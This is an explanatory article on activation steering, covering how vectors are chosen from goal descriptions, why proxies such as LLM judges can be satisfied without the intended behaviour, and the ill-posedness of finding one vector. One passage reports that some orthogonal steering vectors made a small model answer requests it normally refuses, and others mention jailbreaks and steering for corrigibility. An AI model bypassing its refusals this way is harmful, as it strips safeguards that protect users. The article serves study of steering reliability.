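# Choosing activation interventions from a plain-language goal, and the risk of satisfying only a proxy

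## Activation steering and goals stated in words

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing which small piece of text is likely to come next. People usually control the model with instructions in its prompt, and developers can also retrain it. Activation steering instead alters the numbers the model computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers first chose these alterations by hand. Some newer systems accept a goal description, a short text such as "be empathetic and supportive", and choose the alteration automatically.

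A plain-language goal describes what a person wants in many different situations. The system has to use a narrower measure that it can compute, such as a loss it minimises during training or another model's rating of the output. An intervention can therefore score well without producing what the person wanted, and this failure cannot be detected from the score alone.

### Activations and additive steering

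A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation there. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a change at one layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

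Additive steering deliberately changes the activation h at a chosen layer to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The model then computes the later layers from this new activation.

If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explained why using a simplified model. In it, each candidate next token has a score with two parts: one depends on the prompt, and the other is α times a quantity that depends only on the vector. As α grows, tokens related to the target gain probability, while the probability of unrelated tokens peaks early and then falls. At still higher α, the vector's part outweighs the prompt's part, and probability concentrates on the few tokens for which the vector's part is largest, whatever the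 user asked. The "sweet spot" between these extremes varies from prompt to prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in practice. Raising α made a model's questions match each of seven target types more closely, but at large values their fluency and formatting got worse.

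### A vector from contrastive pairs

A common recipe for v starts from contrastive pairs, meaning two texts that differ mainly in whether they show the target behaviour. A researcher runs the model on both texts, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the difference-of-means vector. Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and three pairs of replies to users in distress:

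| Pair | Supportive reply | Dismissive reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (−1, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

So v = (3, 1). Adding αv to a new activation h = (1, 0) gives (4, 1) when α = 1, which is close to the supportive average. When α = 10, it gives (31, 10), which is far from anything in the table, so the later layers receive a value unlike those the examples produced.

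The choice of pairs matters even here. Without the third pair, v becomes (2.5, 0.5), which points in a slightly different direction. Suppose the first number tracks warmth and the second tracks the length of the reply. The supportive examples were longer on average, so v will push the model toward long replies as well as warm ones, even if the researcher wanted only one of these effects.

Careful pairing reduces this problem. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) paired multiple-choice texts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end, so that most of what they shared would cancel. They also averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Two free-form replies to a distressed user are much harder to match because they will differ in length, vocabulary and amount of advice, and any consistent difference remains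 after the subtraction.

### From a pair of prompts to a description

In the earliest form of the method, the user specified a vector with two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations on a new prompt. After the words "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The technique, which they called activation addition, needed no training, but the user still had to choose the prompts, the layer and the strength.

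Turner and colleagues used one pair, but later researchers wrote many and then had language models generate them. When a system accepts a description alone, it selects the contrast, and the person no longer sees or chooses it. This matters because different contrasts give different vectors. The opposite of "love" could be hate or indifference, and the opposite of "empathetic and supportive" could be hostile, curt, or merely businesslike.

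Some of these systems use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called an SAE feature and usually has a short text label, such as "conciseness". Raising a feature's value adds more of its direction to the residual stream, so this is additive steering with directions that have already been learned. *Auto Steer*, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a description of a behaviour and generates examples with and without it. It then picks the features that best distinguish the two groups and sets a value for each feature. Goodfire built it because finding the right features and strengths is difficult in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

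Another family of methods uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates parameters for another network, in this case a steering vector. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 16,000 descriptions. In each training step, the hypernetwork generates a vector from a description, and the loss measures how well the steered model predicts a sample response that shows the described behaviour. After training, the hypernetwork can generate vectors for descriptions that weren't in its training data, without any new examples.

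### Why not just write it in the prompt?

Anyone who can type "be empathetic and supportive" into Auto Steer could type it into the prompt instead, and prompting is hard to beat. One advantage of steering is that users can adjust its strength numerically. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit way to adjust the strength of a behaviour continuously. A user can raise the steering strength α from 1 to 1.2, but nobody knows how much stronger "very empathetic" is than "empathetic".

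A prompt is also only part of the text a model reads. Sun and colleagues note that models lose track of instructions and that users write jailbreaks, inputs meant to get around them. A steering vector adds no text to the conversation, so it gives users no instruction to tell the model to ignore, though their words still shape h and can push against the vector. The two methods can also work together. Panickssery and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for corrigibility, roughly its willingness to accept changes to itself. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a suitable system prompt, and 0.93 with both the prompt and the vector. The combination did not help for sycophancy, where adding the vector to the prompt lowered the corresponding probability from 0.67 to 0.63.

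Some researchers use steering to study a model, with no intention of deploying the steered version. They add a direction and see whether the output changes, which tests whether the direction helps cause the behaviour. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses steering vectors this way. The study extracts a vector for each mechanism of empathy and compares the vectors to see whether the mechanisms share one direction inside the model, which can't be determined from scores on finished responses.

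All of this requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

### What "be empathetic and supportive" asks for

Suppose a user writes that her father went into hospital on Tuesday, that she has an exam on Friday, and that her tutor has refused to move it. The assistant could express sorrow, call her feelings valid and urge her to be kind to herself, but that reply would also suit a lost job or a broken engagement. It could instead address the clash of dates by asking whether the tutor knew about her father when refusing to move the exam, and by suggesting she go to whoever handles exam deferrals. That reply might contain only one short sentence of sympathy.

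The intended behaviour is what the person who wrote the goal description wants the model to do across the situations that matter to them. Most people who ask for empathy and support would want something much closer to the reply about the exam. No system can measure the intended behaviour directly, so each uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a training loss, a classifier score or a judge's rating. Proxy satisfaction means scoring well on the proxy without producing the intended behaviour. Shallow steering means producing the surface signs of a behaviour, such as its vocabulary or tone, without the rest of it. The stock condolences are a mild case. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small test of Auto Steer on ten goals, reports a cruder one. When steered toward creativity and asked for a story about a magical forest, the model produced text that began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

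Shallow steering and proxy satisfaction often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A strict judge may give the stock condolences a low score, in which case the steering is shallow but doesn't satisfy the proxy. For the opposite case, *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) chose α for its emotional vector partly by the probability that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment. A reply like "You've got this, Friday will be great!" might score well on that measure without even sounding empathetic.

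The proxy in most of this research is an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's responses against a written rubric. Judges are cheap and fast, and they can be good on general chat, where *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But agreement varies with the task, and judges tend to favour their own text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. Its marks for style and language were close to those of the human examiners, but it gave much higher marks for substance, largely overlooking the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners had flagged. If the same holds for empathy, a judge will be more reliable on a reply's tone than on whether the reply shows an understanding of the user.

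Human raters, too, can give high scores to formulaic replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave three unsteered models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, against 3.71 for human writers. Yet 83–90% of the models' replies fitted a single template of paraphrase, validation, advice and similar moves, and only about 1% to 11% asked the person a question. The replies were not necessarily shallow, since nearly all of them restated something from the post, and people may want validation more than questions. A rubric can try to account for formulaic replies, and *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) does so by ranking replies that fit the user's own circumstances above templated ones.

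### From description to score

An automated steering system takes a person's description of a goal, chooses an intervention, applies it to the model's activations, and scores the resulting outputs. What the person meant can be lost at any of these steps.

To turn the description into an intervention, the system must supply everything the words leave out. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, one of the supportive texts used to build the vector opens with "That sounds really tough." If most of the supportive examples open like that and the dismissive ones do not, the vector will encode the opening along with any real attention to the user. Even an example that clearly shows empathy can yield a poor vector for producing it, because the result also depends on where in the examples the system reads activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only where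 the activations came from and kept the method of adding the vector fixed. Activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour gave an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for activations averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour.

On a real prompt, additive steering adds the same αv to every activation, regardless of its starting value, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the best strength depends on the context. A strength that makes a reply about an exam slightly warmer may be too much for a reply about a tax form.

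Even a well-placed shift in a model's activations may change its text very little. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that steering a model along directions that detect empathy in its activations has at most a partial effect on automated empathy scores.

The last step turns outputs into a score, which can leave out much of the goal, as the running example shows. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, gave Auto Steer 14 descriptions, one of them "empathetic and supportive". GPT-4o-mini wrote the grading criteria for each and then graded the responses. Its rubric for a related goal, "be emotional and empathetic", gives up to two points for emotional expression, two for understanding and one for a caring tone, so an emotional reply that shows no understanding of the user's situation can score three out of five. The test prompts were multiple-choice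 exam questions in subjects such as algebra and law. None came from a person in difficulty, so there was no situation to understand. Steering still raised the empathy score from about 1.1 to between 4 and 5 in most cases, while coherence and accuracy fell. That rise might be partial success for an operator who wanted warm wording around technical answers, but it is hardly evidence that the student with the exam on Friday would get a useful reply.

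## Why a description does not determine one intervention

A researcher finds out what a steering vector does by adding it to the activations and reading the output. An automated steering system instead starts from a description of the output and must work back to a vector. Working back from an effect to a cause is called an inverse problem, and many inverse problems have no single answer.

Let c be the goal description and v the intervention. The forward map B takes an intervention to the behaviour it produces, meaning the model's responses across all prompts. The system has to find a v for which B(v) fits c. Medical scanning poses a better-defined version of this problem, which Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) write as y = Au in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*. For a CT scan, u is the unknown slice through the patient's body, y is the set of X-ray measurements, and A is the known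 physics that links them. In steering, c is less definite than y because many behaviours would satisfy the description. Nor can anyone compute B in full, since that would mean running the model on every possible prompt.

Choosing a steering vector from a description can break all three conditions that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902 for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, it must be unique, and it must depend continuously on the data, so that a tiny error in the data can't cause a large jump in the answer. A problem that breaks any of these conditions is ill-posed.

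### Existence: one vector for every prompt

Additive steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers to adjust, while each new prompt adds requirements for how the model should respond. Schönlieb and Shumaylov note that a linear system with more equations than unknowns may have no exact solution. Similarly, if an operator wants the model to be warm toward a distressed student and brisk about tax forms, there may be no single vector that produces both.

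In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often a fixed vector fails in this way. They took 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, and built difference-of-means vectors for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 250 examples per dataset. They then used 500 other prompts per dataset to test whether steering raised the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. Steering raised this preference on average but lowered it on about a third of the prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, some vectors also lowered the average preference.

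This was partly predictable from the training examples. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions. The average of scattered differences was a poor summary of any of them. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along the vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behaviour along one coherent direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same experiments, Braun (2026) attributes the failures to the method itself, arguing that adding a constant vector is too simple to match many behaviours.

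If that is right, then for some goals no single vector works, and a better search would not help. The experiments can't quite establish this, because the difference of means is only one way to construct a vector, and another vector might have done better on the same prompts.

When the description c is vague, it is more likely that at least one vector satisfies it, but c gives less basis for choosing among the vectors that do. For example, a great many vectors will produce output that fits "a warmer tone".

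### Two kinds of ambiguity

A description can fail to determine one intervention for two separate reasons. Many behaviours may fit its words, and many interventions may produce the same observed behaviour.

The stock condolences and the practical reply about the exam both fit "be empathetic and supportive", so the description doesn't determine which the model should produce. Even a one-word goal can be read in more than one way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector for agreeableness from contrasts such as responding "warmly and supportively" to a colleague's proposal versus pushing back sharply on it. This treats agreeableness as approval, but someone who wanted a model that disagrees pleasantly would have written different pairs. Their example for formality contrasts a professional email about quarterly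 performance with a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the medium and the recipient change along with the formality.

The user could resolve this kind of ambiguity by saying more about the goal. But even if they specified exactly how the model should answer each of a hundred test prompts, different vectors could produce those answers and then have different effects on the next prompt. Further explanation from the user would not reveal this difference, because it lies in how the model computes its output.

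### Directions with no effect on the output

A short derivation shows how two different vectors can act identically. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, as a function of the activation h at the steered layer. For small changes,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here J is the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities with a row for each logit and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which that logit changes as that number changes. Now suppose that some non-zero vector v0 satisfies Jv0 = 0. Then

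J(v + v0) = Jv + Jv0 = Jv,

so v and v + v0 have the same first-order effect on the output. The same is true of v + βv0 for any number β, which gives infinitely many vectors that look alike from the outside. The set of all such v0 is the null space of J. Its dimension is d minus the rank of J, where d is the length of the activation and the rank is the number of independent directions that affect the output.

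Suppose a model has three numbers in its activation and two outputs, and J has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The third number has no effect on either output, so adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) to the activation changes the outputs by the same amount, (1, 0). Yet the second vector is about five times as long and points mostly along the third coordinate.

J depends on the activation at which it is computed, and so on the prompt. Two vectors that have the same effect on one prompt can therefore have different effects on another. On another prompt the Jacobian might be J′, with rows (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (1, 0, 0) still moves the first output by 1, but (1, 0, 5) now moves it by 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3. If the first output is warmth, a developer who tested only on prompts of the first kind would find the two vectors equally good, but (1, 0, 5) would triple the intended effect on prompts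 of the second kind.

The example also shows how testing on more than one prompt can help. J′ has a null direction, (−0.4, 0, 1), but it differs from J's, so no non-zero vector has zero effect on both prompts. Two vectors act identically across a set of prompts, to first order, only if their difference lies in the null space of every Jacobian in the set. Adding a prompt can shrink that shared null space but never enlarge it. Even a single reply involves many Jacobians, since each new token changes the context for the next.

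### Evidence from random perturbations

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this ambiguity is severe in real models. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at their middle layers toward five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each v was the difference of means over 50 contrastive pairs. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering by v with steering by v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to v.

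Pretrained classifiers scored the trait in each output. Differences were measured by Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where a value below 0.2 is conventionally negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. But in a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, the mean d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, and reached 0.291 for sentiment on Qwen.

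They also compared two ways of extracting a vector from the same pairs, the difference of means and the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet the trait scores the vectors produced differed by a d of at most about 0.25.

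The algebra behind the argument is sound for any one prompt whose Jacobian has a null space. The experiments are weaker support. One reason is that they use perturbations orthogonal to v, which need not be in the null space of J. In the three-number example, (0, 1, 0) is orthogonal to (1, 0, 0), but it changes the second output by one unit.

It is also unclear how large the null space is. J has one row per vocabulary token and so has far more rows than columns, which means its shape doesn't guarantee any null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 94% of Llama's activation space and 86% of Qwen's is inert, based on effective ranks of 57 and 139 that they computed from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. The covariance describes where activations usually vary, whereas J describes which changes the later layers respond to, so a direction that activations rarely take may still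 have a strong effect when an intervention pushes along it. With one activation per prompt, the covariance also can't have a rank above 199 in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the low-variance space and the null space.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes Jacobians from the middle block to the last block of four models, with a separate matrix for each of 768 combinations of prompt and token. Their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of several perpendicular directions, roughly follow power laws. A power law declines gradually and never reaches zero, which suggests that the matrices have many weak directions but no clear boundary where a null space begins. A weak direction can still matter if a vector has a large component along it.

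*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a modified Jacobian, taken with respect to the input embeddings, has very low rank for a given input, which fits the idea that few directions matter at any one time. But for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to words about bridges and the local geography, including the Golden Gate Bridge. Directions this specific to one prompt are unlikely to matter for a question about an exam.

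This is relevant to the strongest claim in the non-identifiability paper, that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity. The claim requires all prompts to share a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that they do, reasoning that all prompts probe the same output subspace, but they don't measure whether the null space is shared.

Their own logit measurements are evidence against the perturbations being invisible. They gave the orthogonal vector the same length as v and measured distances between the model's next-token logits. A perturbation in the null space would have produced a distance near zero.

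| Trait | Qwen: no steering to v | Qwen: v to v + perturbation | Llama: no steering to v | Llama: v to v + perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.73 | 40.93 | 119.12 | 64.36 |
| Sentiment | 67.56 | 62.79 | 87.67 | 61.84 |
| Truthfulness | 113.06 | 118.24 | 206.04 | 121.33 |
| Politeness | 53.14 | 52.95 | 116.88 | 98.70 |
| Agreeableness | 75.66 | 64.64 | 119.98 | 85.01 |

On Qwen, the orthogonal perturbation moved the logits about as far as steering did, and on Llama it moved them 54–84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which a random vector of the same length replaces v. The orthogonal perturbation moved the logits only 47–73% as far as this replacement did, but the replacement removes v's effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, their distances should combine like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle.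 For formality on Qwen, this predicts a distance of √(43.73² + 40.93²) ≈ 59.9, close to the measured 57.78. The orthogonal perturbation therefore seems about as disruptive as any other random vector.

The small differences in trait scores need another explanation. v itself may have barely changed the scores, in which case v and v plus a perturbation would agree trivially. The paper plots the scores as α rises from 0 to 3 but gives no effect size for v against no steering, so a reader can't compare 0.119 with the effect of v. The perturbation may also have been small relative to v. The tests on trait scores added a vector of length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, the addition would have turned it by only about six degrees.

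The comparison of extraction methods raises a similar doubt. A principal component defines a line but not which direction along it is positive, and the paper describes no step that fixes this sign. If the sign was left to chance and both vectors had large effects, the vectors should have pushed the trait in opposite directions in some of the ten comparisons, producing a large d, but this happened in none of them.

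A test across different topics and genres also found a larger discrepancy. For truthfulness and agreeableness, Cohen's d between v and the perturbed vector was about 0.7 on prompts like those used for extraction. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d already divides by the spread of the scores, so a wide spread alone doesn't explain it.

The paper gives a reason why a perturbation could change the logits without changing the trait. Steering shifts many tokens consistently toward the trait, while a random vector shifts them incoherently, so its effects on the trait tend to cancel. This is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Two vectors can get the same trait score while producing noticeably different outputs, because the score doesn't measure those differences. This ambiguity is still serious for someone choosing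 a vector by its score, but unlike a true null-space ambiguity, it could be reduced by a better measure of the output.

### Hundreds of vectors that write code

Random perturbations test whether small accidental changes to a vector affect the behaviour, while a deliberate search can look for vectors orthogonal to the original. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, began with a layer-8 vector that made the model answer every question in Python code. The search recorded the layer-16 activations that this vector produced, then used gradient descent to find a new layer-8 vector that produced nearly the same activations, while removing any part of it that pointed along an earlier vector. Repeating this gave a long series of mutually orthogonal vectors.

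More than 800 of the orthogonal vectors made the model write code, mostly Python and occasionally JavaScript. The goal "write code" therefore seemed to have hundreds of unrelated solutions. The model's activations have 2,048 numbers, so a set of orthogonal vectors could contain at most 2,048. Later vectors in the series worked less well, and most of those past the thousandth produced refusals or made the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

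The vectors may be related even though they are orthogonal, because orthogonal vectors can share a component. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both contain some of (1, 0). Suppose that a single direction causes the model to write code and that each vector contains a little of it. The squared cosines between that direction and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors could not all have a cosine above 1/√800, or about 0.035. Vectors with such a small component in that direction would have to be long to work. The new vectors did need a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the experimenter scaled some of them down to 7, the model went back to refusing.

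Averaging the vectors should preserve whatever they share, and the averages did produce code after rescaling. Before rescaling, the mean of the first 20 produced a refusal. This doesn't contradict the explanation, because the mean of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only about 4.5, which is too short to expect any effect. Rescaled averages worked less consistently for the three other behaviours in the experiment.

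Another explanation is that the vectors converge later in the model. The layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly identical activations. On a new question about feeding a cat, different code vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. This similarity is informative because the search had forced it on its own prompt but not on this one. Both explanations could be true.

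If the vectors work because of their shared component, there is something close to a single "write code" direction, and the vectors differ mainly in what else they contain. That is somewhat reassuring for a researcher who wants to know how the model represents code. It is less useful to an operator, because most of a vector of length 20 would then have little effect on the tested prompts but could affect other prompts, as the third number did in the worked example.

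Vectors trained for other purposes show a similar pattern. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors trained on different sets of questions for the model Gemma-3 12B. Several align closely, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. One aligns with none of the others but still transfers to a dataset on which another was trained. However, that vector comes from layer 3, and different layers may represent the same information differently, so a low cosine similarity between vectors from different layers is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than a low similarity within one layer.

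### Stability: small changes in the data

Even when an inverse problem has exactly one solution, that solution can be too sensitive to errors in the target to be useful in practice. Let J have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), so the second number in the activation has only a weak effect. The only solution is v = (1, 0) if the desired change in the outputs is (1, 0), but v = (1, 2) if it is (1, 0.02). Changing the target by 0.02 therefore turns v by more than 60 degrees. Small singular values magnify errors in the target because inverting J divides by them.

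Difference-of-means vectors avoid that division because they are computed by averaging activations, without inverting J. They still depend on which examples are averaged. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely, while vectors built from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99. Braun also compared vectors from small samples with one built from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The behaviours that were hardest to steer also needed the most examples for their vectors to stabilise. An automated system that writes only a couple of dozen examples may therefore return a noticeably different vector each time it runs on the same description.

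A large sample makes the vector for one prompt format very precise, but it doesn't determine which format to use. Braun and colleagues presented the same questions in seven formats, which varied in whether they began with an instruction, whether they included five worked examples before the question, and whether the answer was already filled in. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. They differed partly because some formats take the activation from the point just before the model answers, while others take it from the answer itself, where the model is computing something else. Yet all seven formats had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best.

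Training on the same data can produce different vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes vectors trained to make a model treat a codename as a known concept, for instance "City 12345" as London. Vectors trained with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious choice, the activations for the real concept minus those for the codename, although that vector also performed well when added at early layers. When many vectors achieve a low loss, incidental factors such as the random starting point can determine which one training reaches.

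### How regularisation chooses one solution

The standard remedy for an ill-posed problem is regularisation, which replaces the problem with a related one that has a single, stable answer. In its most common form, the system looks for the v that minimises

‖Jv − y‖² + λR(v).

The first term measures how far the effect of v is from the target y. The regulariser R(v) penalises solutions that seem implausible on other grounds, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Schönlieb and Shumaylov state a theorem for linear problems with a strongly convex R (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The minimiser then exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. As the noise in the data and λ shrink together at a suitable rate, the minimiser approaches the solution with the smallest R among those that fit.

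Hadamard's conditions now hold, but they would also hold for any other strongly convex R. The theorem guarantees that there is one answer, but not that R reflects what the user wants.

Suppose a system can raise two features in a model, one that produces sympathetic phrases and one that produces questions about the user's situation. An LLM judge's empathy score rises by 2 for each unit of the phrase feature and by 1 for each unit of the question feature, and the system needs a rise of 2. Raising the phrase feature by a units and the question feature by b units achieves this whenever 2a + b = 2.

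| How the pair is chosen | Phrases (a) | Questions (b) | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute values (sparsity) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest length | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Closest to normal activations, if phrases normally vary three times as much | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2 |
| What the student with the exam would want | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule selects one answer, and every answer satisfies the proxy, but none selects the reply that includes a question about whether the tutor knew about her father.

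A penalty on length favours the smallest movement that raises the score. This is a sensible safeguard because large interventions make text incoherent, and it would have excluded the long code vectors in favour of the original. In the null-space example, it selects (1, 0, 0) over (1, 0, 5). But if the user wanted the stronger effect on the second kind of prompt, the shorter vector would be wrong, and nobody could tell this from data on the first kind. A length penalty can also suppress effects that are hard to produce. With the earlier Jacobian, whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), a penalty of λ = 0.01 times the squared length of v, and a target of (1, 0.02), the solution is about (0.99, 0.02). This solution is stable but produces only 1% of the requested change in the second output.

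*AlphaSteer* (2025) applies a length penalty to a more flexible intervention. To make a model refuse certain requests, it learns a matrix that computes a steering vector from the current activation. The fit minimises the distance between the computed vectors and a set of target vectors, plus a penalty on the size of the matrix. A projection first removes part of each activation, and any activation it removes entirely receives no steering. Together, the projection and the penalty narrow a large set of possible matrices to one with an explicit formula. They reflect the designers' view that a good intervention should be small and leave some activations alone.

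Sparsity means using as few features as possible, which makes an intervention easier to inspect. It suits goals that correspond to one labelled feature. But "Be empathetic and supportive" probably requires several things, such as noticing the conflict between two dates and adjusting the advice to it, and a sparse solution will tend to keep whichever raises the score most per unit of intervention. Sparsity also doesn't always produce a unique answer. If the two features raised the score equally, every non-negative mixture of them with the same total would have the same sum of absolute values.

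One reason to keep activations close to normal is that steering may otherwise put the model into states that no prompt can produce. But normal activations reflect what the model already tends to do. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that unsteered models seldom ask questions of a person seeking support. A rule that favors typical activations would therefore count against an intervention that makes the model ask more questions, even when the user had asked for empathy because the usual replies were too generic.

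The remaining option is to learn from data which solutions are plausible. In the Bayesian version of regularisation, R(v) is the negative logarithm of a prior probability, so minimising it favours vectors that seemed likely before the system considered the current goal. A hypernetwork trained on thousands of descriptions does something similar without an explicit prior. Given a new description, it produces the kind of vector that training rewarded for similar descriptions. If the sample responses for "empathetic" goals were mostly condolences, the hypernetwork will have learned to produce vectors that steer the model towards condolences.

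Such a prior can mislead, as an example from medical imaging shows. When a CT scanner measures the body from only a limited range of angles, the data leave much of the image undetermined, and a learned method fills in the rest from its training. Schönlieb and Shumaylov describe a learned reconstruction that scored better than traditional methods on two standard measures of image quality but contained structures that were not in the original object.

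## Building an intervention from generated examples and labelled features

When a person types "be empathetic and supportive", a steering system receives a description but no data. The system can have a language model write examples of the behaviour, or it can search a library of SAE features for labels that resemble the description.

### How Auto Steer turns a description into feature edits

Goodfire's Auto Steer generates texts with and without the described behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises a value for each feature. It returns a short list of edits. Sprejer and colleagues describe each edit as a feature's identifying number paired with the value to give that feature.

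The edits work as follows. The SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which reproduces h apart from a small error e:

h = Df + b + e.

The columns of D are the feature directions and b is a constant. To steer, the system replaces f with an edited list f′ and leaves e alone, so the new activation is

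h′ = Df′ + b + e = h + D(f′ − f).

If the edits raise one feature by 2 and another by 1, the activation h becomes h plus twice the first feature's direction plus the second's. The edits therefore act as a steering vector built from a few labelled directions. Some systems instead hold a feature at a fixed value, so the change is smaller on prompts where the feature is already active.

The description mainly influences the result when Auto Steer generates the texts. Unless the optimisation refers back to the description, every later step depends only on those texts. If the supportive texts all offer condolences, the features that separate the groups will be features of condolence, however well the optimiser works.

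Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists two alternatives. A user can search for features by label, or supply two datasets and ask which features distinguish them. The second takes more work, but the user chooses the contrast and can inspect it.

New users can't count on access to any of these tools. Goodfire launched Auto Steer as part of Ember, a hosted service for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* lists the SAE demo and API as deprecated. Goodfire now offers Silico, which its *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as a platform for understanding and debugging models, with access on request. Goodfire also released its SAE for the 8B model openly, so researchers can still build something similar.

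### What else the examples have in common

The supportive replies in the earlier worked example were also longer, and their length ended up in the vector. A shared topic has the same effect. Suppose an activation is a baseline, plus a vector t if the text is supportive, plus a vector g if the text is about a hospital. If a fraction p of the supportive texts and a fraction q of the others are about hospitals, the difference of means is

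v = t + (p − q)g.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, v = t + 0.8g, so the vector will push the model toward hospitals as well as support. Generating more texts makes the estimate of v more precise but does not remove the hospital component. The same calculation applies to length, with the difference in average length replacing p − q.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested how topic skew in the examples affects steering for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge rates steered text. It compared a set of examples with the natural mix of topics to a set of the same size in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. For a vector computed from average activations, the score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the over-represented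 topic, so it largely represented that topic.

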